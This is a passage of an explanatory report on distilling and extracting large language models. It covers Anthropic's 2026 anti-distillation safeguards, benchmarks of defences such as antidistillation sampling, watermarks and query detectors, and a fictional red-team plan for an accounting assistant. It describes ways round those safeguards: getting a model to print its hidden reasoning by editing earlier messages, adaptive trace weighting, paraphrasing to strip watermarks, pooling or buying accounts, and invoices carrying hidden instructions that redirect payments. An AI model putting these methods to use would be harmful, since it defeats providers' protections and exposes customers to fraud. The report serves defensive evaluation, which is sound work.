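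There is even less evidence about how much the accused companies' models gained. Anthropic says the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but gives no measurement. Measuring the effect would require training two copies of the same model, one on Claude's replies and the other on different material, such as DeepSeek-R1's open traces. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, small models trained on those open traces performed about as well as those trained on reconstructed traces.

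The AI research newsletter Interconnects describes the benefits of distillation as uneven in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. Just Security takes the opposite view, arguing that China's apparent efficiency gains clearly did not come from engineering alone, but it cites the American companies' own disclosures.

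Anthropic also has a political interest in the findings. In its February post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. That interest is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't disprove the reported traffic. Large-scale collection seems likely on the evidence published so far, but the exact counts and the benefit to any particular model remain unverified.

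### Anthropic's October 2026 safeguards

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the collection of Claude's reasoning. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". The company also claimed a false positive rate below 0.1%. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it accused the Chinese company Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

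Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains one of the changes. Claude's encrypted reasoning now works only if the customer sends it back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. Otherwise the service returns an error or, if the customer prefers, discards the reasoning and continues. Some models also reject reasoning from an unrelated account. Panfilov and colleagues had proposed both restrictions. Anthropic now confirms that a user could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the messages before it, which supports the Panfilov group's claim to have recovered real traces.

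The first restriction applies to every account on two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four others, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026. Anthropic says it began with new accounts because abuse was most concentrated among them. An attacker might respond by buying older accounts.

Some honest customers also have to change their software, because programs that shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools can trigger the new error. Anthropic offers replacements for these functions and warns that customers who instead let the service discard the reasoning may use significantly more output tokens. It isn't clear whether the false positive rate includes honest requests that fail this check.

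The claimed fall of 90% to 99% depends on how much extraction Anthropic can see. The number of tokens it observes is the true number multiplied by the share it detects. Suppose distillers extracted 100 million reasoning tokens a month before the change and Anthropic detected 90% of them:

| | Tokens extracted | Share detected | Tokens observed | Observed fall | True fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
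| Before | 100 million | 90% | 90 million | | |
| After, same detection | 10 million | 90% | 9 million | 90% | 90% |
| After, worse detection | 50 million | 18% | 9 million | 90% | 50% |
| After, much worse detection | 100 million | 9% | 9 million | 90% | None |

Detection could get worse because the most easily noticed attackers lose access first, and the rest have a reason to hide better. Anthropic's September report describes a case, again unrelated to distillation, in which the operator of a banned research platform returned within days under new identities. But if Anthropic's detection improved over the same period, the true fall was larger than the reported one.

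The measure also covers only reasoning tokens. If an attacker gave up on the hidden reasoning and trained a surrogate on Claude's final answers, the measure would count that as a success for the safeguards.

The Straits Times reports Anthropic's statement that the system is about as robust as the company's safeguards against helping people build biological weapons, but gives no details of internal tests and names no outside organisation that has checked either figure. An independent evaluator could check the figures by attempting extraction, with Anthropic's permission, from accounts unknown to the company's detection team. The evaluator could then use its own records to measure how much extraction the company missed.

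### How many flags are correct

When attacks are rare, most flags can be wrong even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, as with the safeguards for coding agents. Suppose a service receives 10 million legitimate requests, wrongly flags 0.1% of them (10,000), and correctly flags 90% of extraction requests. The 90% is an assumption, unrelated to the fall that Anthropic reported.

| Extraction requests | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
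| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. If a provider's other safeguards cut extraction from 50,000 requests to 1,000, most of the detector's flags will become wrong, and it will flag 11 legitimate requests for every extraction request it catches. A provider that automatically bans flagged accounts would therefore have to reconsider that policy as extraction falls.

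A second check can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the provider examines payment details and timing for every flagged request, and this check confirms 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. In the second row, 810 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain, so 89% would be correct. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a legitimate business that sends automated requests from several accounts might fail both.

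The effect of a false positive rate also depends on what the provider counts. Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.3% applies to batches of 1,500 requests. Ten million legitimate requests make about 6,667 batches, so their detector would raise about 20 false alarms, covering 30,000 requests. The Straits Times does not say whether Anthropic's 0.1% refers to requests, conversations or accounts. If it refers to accounts, a service with a million legitimate customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them.

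## Testing whether defences survive, 2025 and 2026

An attacker whose queries look ordinary will get past a detector and collect the replies. A provider can prepare for this by changing its replies so that a surrogate model trained on them learns less, or by setting up a way to recognise the surrogate later. The inventors of such defences usually tested them against an attacker who trained on the replies as received and did nothing else. In 2026 several groups tested attackers who did more, and the defences generally looked weaker.

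### Replies that teach badly

Anti-distillation methods are meant to make a model's replies poor training material while keeping them useful to customers. The best known is antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Yash Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. ADS adjusts the victim model's token probabilities before sampling, so that the tokens a surrogate would learn most from appear less often.

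The provider can't know which model the attacker will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. For each candidate token, it estimates how much the proxy would improve at some task, such as mathematics, by training on that token. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, express the principle like this, with v as the estimate:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−λv)

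The symbol ∝ means the provider then scales the results to add up to one, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the victim has two candidate tokens, one with a probability of 60% and a v of 1, and the other with a probability of 40% and a v of 0. With λ at 1, the defence lowers the more instructive token to 36% and raises the other to 64%.

A strong defence setting can ruin the model's text. One trace in *The Distillation Game* starts with a sensible sentence about a spaceship and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. Among other methods, DOGe retrains the victim's last layer so that its replies mislead a proxy, and Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite each reply before the customer sees it.

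### Marks in the text and probes for the suspect

A provenance signal may let a provider identify a copy of its model, though it doesn't prevent the copying. In one method, called Radioactivity, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary is favoured at each step. The provider adds 2 to the logits of the favoured tokens, which multiplies their weight by about 7.4. If their combined probability would have been 25%, it becomes 71%.

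A surrogate may inherit this preference. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that direct training makes a surrogate more likely to produce the victim's exact words, along with the marks they carry. The provider can check for this by collecting text from a suspect model and counting favoured tokens. About 250 of every 1,000 tokens should be favoured by chance. If the provider finds 300, the probability of getting at least that many by chance, called the p-value, is about 1 in 5,000. A very small p-value suggests that the suspect trained on marked replies.

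Tests of whether a suspect model was derived from the victim model don't need a watermark, so a provider can use them even if it released its replies unaltered. DuFFin asks both models the same diagnostic questions and counts how often they choose the same answer. This is a fidelity score on inputs the provider chose, so it needs a baseline from unrelated models.

### Why the measures don't add up to one score

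| Kind of defence | It succeeds if | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-distillation | The surrogate performs worse | Change in capability and fidelity |
| Provenance signal | The surrogate carries the mark | Detector score, compared with a surrogate trained on unmarked replies |
| Ancestry test | Copies score higher than unrelated models | How well the scores separate the two groups |
| Query detector | It flags extraction and leaves customers alone | Detection rate and false positive rate |

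Suppose a surrogate trained on altered replies is as accurate as one trained on the originals, but a watermark test on its text gives a p-value of one in a million. The defence has succeeded completely as a watermark and failed completely as an anti-distillation method. A provider couldn't judge either aim from an average of the two measures. The average would also depend on incidental choices such as how much text the tester collects, because more text lowers a marked surrogate's p-value even though the defence hasn't changed.

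### Six attacks under the same conditions

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark published in October 2026, keeps these measures separate. It compares six attacks that use only the victim model's text output.

| Attack | Where the queries come from | What the surrogate learns from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SeqKD | A fixed pool | The victim's replies, word for word |
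| Model Leeching | The same pool, put into templates | Only the answer, with the surrounding text stripped out |
| QEDKS | Three seed questions, expanded with templates and follow-up questions | The victim's replies |
| SODA | The fixed pool | Pairs of replies, with the victim's marked as better than the surrogate's |
| LoRD | The fixed pool | Its own attempts, ranked with the help of the victim's reply |
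| GAD | The fixed pool | A second model that tries to tell its replies from the victim's |

The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every surrogate began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four-fifths of the query pool came from real conversations with chatbots, and the rest came from public question sets. The researchers measured capability as average accuracy on six public tests. They measured fidelity on 3,000 open-ended prompts using BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score about 0. The researchers ran all six attacks with 1,000 queries, and also ran four of them with 100 and 10,000.

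| Attack | Accuracy: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| LoRD | | 57.41% | | | 0.289 | |
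| GAD | | 55.80% | | | 0.148 | |

At 1,000 queries, SODA and Model Leeching have nearly the same accuracy, but SODA's fidelity is 0.338 and Model Leeching's is 0.073. A surrogate trained only on bare answers can solve problems without responding like the victim model. QEDKS is about two points less accurate than either but has the highest fidelity.

Model Leeching and SODA tie on accuracy, but each does better on a different test. Model Leeching scores 63.35% to SODA's 58.47% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 77.48% to SODA's 85.06% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

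### More queries and worse surrogates

The highest accuracy in the table, 61.68%, came from just 100 queries. The surrogates started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a capable model from the victim's own family, so much of their ability probably didn't come from the attack. The results omit that model's scores before the attack, which are needed to measure how much each attack added.

With 10,000 queries, SeqKD and SODA kept their accuracy but lost more than half their fidelity. Their surrogates' replies had also become more repetitive. Between 40% and 46% of the four-word sequences were repeats, compared with about 12% at 1,000 queries.

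This looks like faulty training rather than a limit on what a model can learn from 10,000 replies. The researchers did not adjust the surrogate's adapter (the small set of added weights they trained) to the size of the dataset, and they always kept the last saved version. A real attacker would have noticed the repetition and stopped training sooner or changed the settings. The experiment shows that a larger budget doesn't always give a stronger attack, so testers should report the best result at or below each budget.

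### Ten defences against three of the attacks

For the defences, the researchers switched to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim and Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate, with 1,000 queries. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the surrogate trained on altered replies instead of ordinary ones:

| Attack | Accuracy with ordinary replies | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
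| SeqKD | 57.62% | −0.83 | −1.07 | −0.34 |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | −3.51 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| SODA | 57.68% | +0.58 | −0.20 | −0.59 |

Only ADS against QEDKS had a substantial effect, and it also cut that surrogate's fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. The other combinations are hard to interpret because there was little to protect. Even with no defence, the SeqKD surrogate had a fidelity of −0.019, so it hardly resembled the victim. QEDKS was less accurate than SODA on the Llama models but almost six points more accurate here, so the ranking of attacks also depends on the models.

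The provenance signals left capability almost unchanged, as they should, but they mostly failed to appear in the surrogates. One of them, GINSEW, adds a regular ripple to the victim's token probabilities, and its detector found almost nothing with or without the ripple. ADFP, a fingerprint from a group that includes some of ADS's inventors, gave no signal for two attacks and a negligible one for QEDKS. Radioactivity's p-values are more worrying:

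| Attack | Trained on unmarked replies | Trained on marked replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |

The detector gave the marked QEDKS surrogate a p-value below one in 30 million, but the surrogate trained without a mark scored practically the same. These p-values were evidently unreliable for this model, perhaps because the detector counted repeated phrases as separate evidence. An accusation based on such a p-value needs a control model trained on similar text without the mark.

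DuFFin did worse than guessing in a test that used 508 multiple-choice probes to compare three extracted surrogates with four models that had not trained on the victim's replies.

| Model | Answers shared with the victim |
| --- | --- |
| Surrogates: SeqKD, SODA, QEDKS | 25.2%, 25.4%, 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the starting point of all three | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.7% |
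| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.5% |

The surrogate outscored the control in only two of the 12 possible pairs. That gives an AUC (the chance that a random surrogate outscores a random control) of 0.167, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The choice of controls made the test harder, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from the same company and generation as the victim, and a test of ancestry might reasonably find a resemblance between them. But Mistral, which comes from a different company, also outscored two of the three surrogates.

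The remaining three defences were query detectors. PRADA and the MMD detector of Liu, Guo and Dong worked as before. SEAT checked whether one customer had sent too many similar queries.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Legitimate batches flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

QEDKS built nearly all of its 1,000 queries from three questions, which makes them easy to spot. SeqKD's queries were mostly things real people had asked a chatbot, so the detectors had almost nothing to find. MMD's failure is more credible because the benchmark's lead author also led the work on MMD. But each batch here held only 50 queries, whereas MMD's inventors had used 1,500. The false positive rates come from only four legitimate batches, so PRADA's 25% is one wrongly flagged batch, and a detector that wrongly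 flagged half of all legitimate batches would still have a one in 16 chance of scoring 0%.

### Rewriting the replies before training

An attacker who suspects a watermark can rewrite the replies before he trains on them. The benchmark tried this in two ways, with a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and by machine translation into French and back. The researchers then trained a fresh SeqKD surrogate on the rewritten text and tested it for the mark, since a mark's disappearance from the text does not reveal what a surrogate would have learned. These are the results for Radioactivity on the Llama models:

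| Training text | p-value | Accuracy | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmarked replies | 0.901 | 58.29% | 0.374 |
| Marked replies | 0.309 | 58.05% | 0.377 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 0.528 | 56.05% | 0.173 |
| Marked, then translated and back | 0.797 | 48.62% | 0.088 |

Rewriting counts as evasion only if the surrogate showed the signal beforehand. The benchmark therefore doesn't count it as evasion for GINSEW and ADFP, which gave no usable signal, but counts it as partial evasion for Radioactivity because the p-value fell and then rose again. Counting Radioactivity is generous, because a p-value of 0.309 means that nearly a third of models that hadn't copied the provider's would show a signal at least as strong, so the provider had no good evidence of copying for the attacker to remove.

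Translation also lowered the surrogate's accuracy by more than nine points and removed most of its fidelity. A better translator might do less damage, but on this evidence an attacker who rewrote everything as a precaution would have harmed their own model without any benefit.

LoRD offers a way to avoid the mark without rewriting. It trains the surrogate mainly on the surrogate's own attempts and uses the victim's reply to decide which attempt is better, so the victim's exact words have less influence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some influence remains, because the method falls back on the victim's reply when the attempts are poor and also uses it to keep training stable. The benchmark did not test LoRD against any provenance signal, so its results can't confirm this advantage.

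### What the customer loses

A test of a defence has to measure its effect on honest customers as well as attackers, because a provider could defeat every attacker by returning nonsense. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured both for nine versions of simpler defences, such as paraphrasing replies, replacing some with deliberately wrong answers, cutting them short, and removing the working. The attacker sent 10,000 queries to the victim, Qwen3-14B, and trained the surrogate, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the replies. The table shows scores on mathematics (MATH500) and programming (HumanEval+). All the victim's scores except the first and last are calculated from the relative losses Jiang reports.

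| Defence | Surrogate, mathematics | Surrogate, programming | Victim, mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Replies cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Jiang concludes that most of these defences hurt customers more than attackers, and that only removing the working protects anything. The first conclusion needs qualifying because the surrogate model may well have gained nothing from the victim's mathematics, leaving no gain for a defence to reduce. Zhang and colleagues measured 71.2% on MATH500 for the same surrogate before any training, higher than the 67.8% it scored in Jiang's test after training on undefended replies, though the two tests may have differed in their details.

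Removing the working also gave an odd result. The victim's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, but if a program only cuts the working out of a finished reply, the final answer should be unchanged. The program probably lost or mangled many of the answers. The surrogate would then have trained on broken replies, which could explain its collapse better than the missing working does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training the same model on answers alone lowered its score by less than three points.

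### Attackers who know the defence

Jiang's attacker was deliberately naive. Any defence that fails against it will also fail against a better attacker, but it may not have tested the surviving defences very hard.

The field learned this from an earlier defence, defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed using distillation to train a classifier that resists altered images. Despite the similar name, the method is unrelated to preventing distillation. On one classifier, it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%, largely because it shrank the gradients the attacker relied on by a factor of about 10³⁰.

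A classifier trained with defensive distillation still made the same mistakes, but an ordinary attack could no longer find them. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled down the classifier's logits to make the gradients usable again, and made two other small changes. Their adaptive attack succeeded on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits.

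Allouah and colleagues applied the same thinking to ADS. Their adaptive attacker receives the same replies as a passive one, but as he trains, he estimates how much each trace would help his surrogate on a separate set of problems. He then gives the trace a weight proportional to e^(ηv), where v is the estimate and η controls how selective he is. Traces full of "raiding" therefore get almost no weight. The formula has the same form as the one for ADS, with the sign reversed.

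They also proposed a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which blends the victim's probabilities with those of a weaker proxy model:

new probability ∝ (victim's probability)^(1−γ) × (proxy's probability)^γ

This defence suppresses tokens to which the victim assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does, on the theory that those tokens contain what a weak model has not yet learned. In the experiments, the victim had seven billion parameters and the surrogate, Llama-3.2-3B, had three billion. MATH is a set of competition problems that are much harder than those in GSM8K.

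| Test and defence | Victim's accuracy | Passive surrogate | Adaptive surrogate | Time to generate replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.64× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.85× |
| MATH, PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.33× |

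On GSM8K, ADS appeared to lower the surrogate's accuracy by 23 points when the attacker was passive. It lowered it by only about five points when the attacker was adaptive, roughly as much as it lowered the victim's own accuracy. The adaptive attacker made no extra queries and rewrote nothing, so a more determined one could probably recover more accuracy. Filtering out bad traces also helped the attacker, but less than weighting them did.

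*The Distillation Game* and *DistillGuard* both find that changing a model's replies offers little protection. The evidence in *The Distillation Game* is stronger because it includes an adaptive attacker, three training runs for each result, and a surrogate from a different model family than the victim. The undefended surrogate also outperformed the defended ones by a clear margin, so the unchanged replies gave it a benefit that a defence could reduce.

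### Training the surrogate further

Weighting the traces changes only the distillation step. AI companies usually follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to favour the approaches that succeed. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a capable attacker would do the same, and that earlier studies stopped measuring too soon.

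Their own comparison supports the point about attackers. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 19.8% on three mathematics tests after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after both. Distillation let the models solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made them succeed more reliably.

They next trained surrogates on traces that ADS had altered to different degrees, and tested the surrogates before and after reinforcement learning. The first column shows how much ADS reduced the victim's performance, as a percentage of its normal score. The other columns show average scores on the same three tests.

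| Traces used for distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| ADS, low (victim loses 10%) | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| ADS, mild (victim loses 30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| ADS, high (victim loses 86%) | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

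The paper's title is based on the Qwen columns. Mild ADS initially lowered the surrogate's score by more than seven points, but the gap was gone after reinforcement learning, so the defence failed to hold the attacker back. Nearly all the benefit of distillation was gone too, which means the attacker had hardly needed the victim. The surrogate that never saw the victim's traces reached 40.3%, against 40.6% for the one trained on unaltered traces, a difference too small for tests of this size to detect.

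On Llama, distillation still added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning, and the defence still worked. Surrogates trained on altered traces scored lower than the one that had skipped distillation, so this attacker would have done better to ignore the replies. Javaheri and colleagues accept that ADS can work in some cases, though they suggest that the surrogate may simply have had a worse teacher. They also consider a 10% loss in the victim's performance too large for any provider to accept, which seems right. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title's, that a defence which looks effective straight after distillation may not look effective later, so testers have to check.

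Their results on reasoning summaries are more damaging to current practice. They had a weak open model expand the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 into full traces, a simpler version of the reconstruction that Zhang and colleagues used. For the Claude and GPT models, they also recovered what appear to be the real traces. After reinforcement learning, surrogates trained on the expanded summaries did about as well on the harder mathematics tests as those trained on the recovered traces. Traces that the weak model wrote without any summaries brought no benefit, so the weak model was not the source of the improvement. On the easier GSM8K, surrogates trained on expanded summaries sometimes did worse.

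### Cost, delay and quality

Defenders can reply that it may be enough to make copying slower or less rewarding, if customers hardly notice. PoE still lowered the adaptive attacker's GSM8K score by seven points, and Allouah and colleagues present it as a practical compromise. A reply that normally takes ten seconds would take about 16 with PoE and 29 with ADS. PoE would probably delay a large commercial model less, because the delay comes from running a small proxy model alongside the victim, and the proxy they tested was almost half the victim's size. Nobody has shown that a much smaller proxy, relative to the victim, would protect a large commercial model equally well.

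PoE also keeps reasoning readable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated PoE's traces as easier for a person to check step by step than those of ADS, and close to the originals. A human who rated 30 traces without knowing which method had produced each one broadly agreed with Claude. However, PoE lowered the victim's accuracy on GSM8K from 87.2% to 81.6%, so customers would get over 40% more wrong answers.

These trade-offs could differ at commercial scale. The four studies from 2026 appeared as preprints, before formal peer review, and their evidence comes mostly from small open models. The largest victim model with altered replies had 72 billion parameters, no surrogate had more than eight billion, and the reinforcement learning experiments stopped at three billion. The tests of ADS and PoE relied heavily on mathematics. A larger surrogate might be misled less easily by corrupted traces, or it might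 already be able to do most of what a small one has to copy. Javaheri and colleagues also attacked commercial models, but only cheaper ones, partly for safety reasons.

They doubt that altering individual replies will ever work as a general defence, because a proof that helps a researcher also helps an attacker. They favour judging many queries together and refusing whole subjects where the risk justifies it. Anthropic already restricts what Claude Fable 5 will answer about cybersecurity, and says this foiled a rival's attempt to distil the model's skills in that field. The restrictions also block legitimate security researchers.

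## How to design and score a complete extraction test

Tally is a fictional hosted assistant for small accountancy firms, and its results below are also fictional. It answers tax questions, looks up client documents that each firm has uploaded, sorts expenses into categories, and drafts payments from invoices for an accountant to approve. Its developer trained the model on tax questions that the developer's own staff had answered. The developer is about to release a new version and wants to know what an attacker could copy, read or change.

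### Permission and assets

The testers first get written permission that names the systems, accounts and dates, limits the number of requests, and gives someone the authority to stop the test. Tally's company can consent only for what it controls, so if it rents servers or builds on another company's model, the testers need the provider's agreement too. They keep real clients' documents out of the test because those clients haven't agreed to it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* avoided most of these problems by attacking open-weight models in a controlled environment. The paper also states that its benchmark does not give anyone permission to extract a model.

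The testers then write down what Tally has to protect.

| Asset | What a failure would look like |
| --- | --- |
| Tax skill | A rival trains a surrogate that answers tax questions nearly as well |
| Hidden reasoning | A customer obtains the reasoning trace behind an answer |
| Clients' documents | A user at one firm reads another firm's files |
| Training records | Tally repeats a staff member's answer that contains personal details |
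| System prompt | A competitor recovers the instructions |
| Payment drafts | The sender of an invoice gets Tally to draft a payment to the wrong account |

Oksuz and colleagues recommend naming the caller, the data subject and the adversary for each attack. These may be three different people, as when an accountant asks Tally about a client's invoice and a dishonest supplier has hidden instructions in it.

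Tax skill is too broad to score as one item, since a rival might want only Tally's knowledge of payroll. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review by Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) of attacks on image classifiers, describes an experiment in which surrogates that copied only some of a victim's classes scored higher than surrogates that copied all of them with the same query budget. The testers therefore score payroll, sales tax and inheritance separately.

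### Everything that Tally returns

| Output | What the testers try to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Answer text | Tax skill, private documents, the system prompt |
| Reasoning summary | Whether it helps to reconstruct useful traces |
| Encrypted reasoning block | Whether another account or conversation will accept it |
| Token counts | Which questions took the most hidden reasoning |
| Expense category and confidence score | Which edits to an invoice move the score |
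| Names of documents consulted | Whether another firm's file names appear |
| Errors and response times | Whether a document exists, even when Tally refuses to show it |

They try these outputs with each setting that a customer can change, such as prefill, which lets the customer write the opening words of the model's reply. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic supported prefill on earlier Claude models and removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A result from a service that allows prefill may not hold for one that doesn't.

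The list should also include processing that customers can't see. Libon and colleagues describe a leak of source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The leaked code showed that the service silently added fabricated tool definitions to some system prompts to defend against distillation. An outside tester who didn't know about such a measure could easily misread the replies. Tally's company therefore tells the testers about every filter and hidden change.

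The company also logs which model answered each request. A joint advisory from three US security agencies, reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), suggests that providers route suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. If Tally switched the testers to a weaker model halfway through the test, their surrogate would learn partly from the wrong model.

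### Attackers and their budgets

| Attacker | Access | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee of a customer | One account | 2,000 requests in a week |
| Rival company | 50 accounts, an open model, rented computers | 5,000 different tax questions, 20,000 requests, 30 days |
| Sender of invoices | None, but one firm uploads what he sends | 200 invoices |
| Operator of an API router | Reads and can alter some firms' traffic | No requests of its own |

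The rival has separate limits on questions and requests because Libon and colleagues distinguish a data budget from a query budget. Good questions take a lot of work to write, but repeating one uses only another request. With 20,000 requests, the rival could ask all 5,000 questions four times and keep the best replies, or ask the 2,000 hardest ones ten times each. A test that asks every question once covers neither strategy.

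Libon and colleagues don't count what the attacker does on his own computers against the budget, because the provider can't control it. They tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that often fills a model's replies with repetition. When they deleted the repetitive passages before training the surrogate, its accuracy rose well above the originally reported figure. This required no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence.

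Oliynyk and colleagues make a different distinction, between the number of queries an attack needs and the number an attacker can make. Most of the image-classifier experiments they reviewed used 10,000 to 50,000 queries. They cite a survey in which some deployed models allowed fewer than 100 queries and others fewer than 1,000, although unlimited access was also common. Tally's rival has 50 accounts because, according to the US agencies, distillers pool premium accounts to avoid usage limits.

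### Isolation and planted data

The testers use AI agents to generate some of the attacks, and an agent could attack something outside the test. On October 16, 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include giving agents as little access as possible, running them on single-use infrastructure, and sending their traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of allowed destinations. For Tally's test, the list contains only the test service.

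The saved replies and trained surrogates also need protection, because a thief would want them. The testers encrypt them, restrict access and set a date for deleting them. But the data may be needed again, as the researchers who measured GPT-3.5's hidden width found after deleting theirs. Tally's company therefore keeps a sealed copy of the logs, while the testers delete their own.

To test for leaks between firms, the testers invent 400 clients and give each one a random 12-character code. They choose 200 clients at random, put their records in a second test firm's document store, and keep the other 200 out of Tally. The attackers work from the first firm's account. If they produce one of the planted codes, they have recovered a record from the second firm's store. If they produce one of the withheld codes, the testers' list must have leaked, which invalidates the result.

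To test whether the model leaks its training records, the company has to plant codes before it trains the model. Strong planted examples may give better estimates of leakage than membership inference alone (Vassilev et al., NIST, 2025).

### How much of the gain depends on the victim

Oksuz and colleagues give a formula for the extra leakage from one kind of output, in their case the explanations that some models return:

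Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the attack's score, A is the attacker, o is the ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows and has, and Q is the query budget. The two terms differ only in e. But as Oksuz and colleagues point out, many studies also change the training method or how the attacker chooses queries, so their Δ includes the effect of those changes too.

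The same reasoning applies to everything the victim returns. The testers train several copies of one open model, each on different material, but keep the questions, training settings and computing power the same. They then test the copies on 1,000 tax questions that don't appear in any of the training material.

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Surrogate before training | 50% |
| Trained on freely available outputs | 62% |
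| Trained on Tally's outputs | 65% |
| Tally itself | 80% |

Training on Tally's outputs raised the score by 15 points, but training on free outputs would have raised it by 12, so only three points of the gain depend on Tally.

The three-point figure is the one to use when the company decides whether to better protect its replies. Even a perfect defence would leave the rival with 62%, so a defence that annoyed customers would be hard to justify.

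The 15-point figure is more relevant if the rival couldn't have used the free outputs, perhaps because nobody had published any in that field or because their licence forbade it. It might also matter in a dispute over the terms of service, because the rival trained on Tally's replies whether or not an alternative existed.

Sometimes the surrogate's final score is a better measure than either gain. If the skill were finding flaws in software, a government might care mainly about that score. Suppose experts thought a model became dangerous at 64%. The last three points would then take the surrogate past the limit, so calling them a small gain would be misleading. If the limit were 60%, the free outputs would already have taken the surrogate past it.

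The three points might understate Tally's contribution because a real rival would probably train on both sets of outputs. If a surrogate trained on both scored 69%, Tally's outputs would add seven points for a rival who already had the free ones. The testers can't predict this result from the other scores, so they need to train that surrogate too.

The free outputs may also derive partly from the victim model. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek used the outputs of American models to help train R1, whose open traces are an obvious choice for a control. If the agencies are right, an American provider that subtracted the gain from training on R1's traces might be subtracting skill that came from its own model. The remaining difference would still show what the provider could prevent by protecting its replies today, but not how much of the surrogate's skill originally came from its model.

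### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

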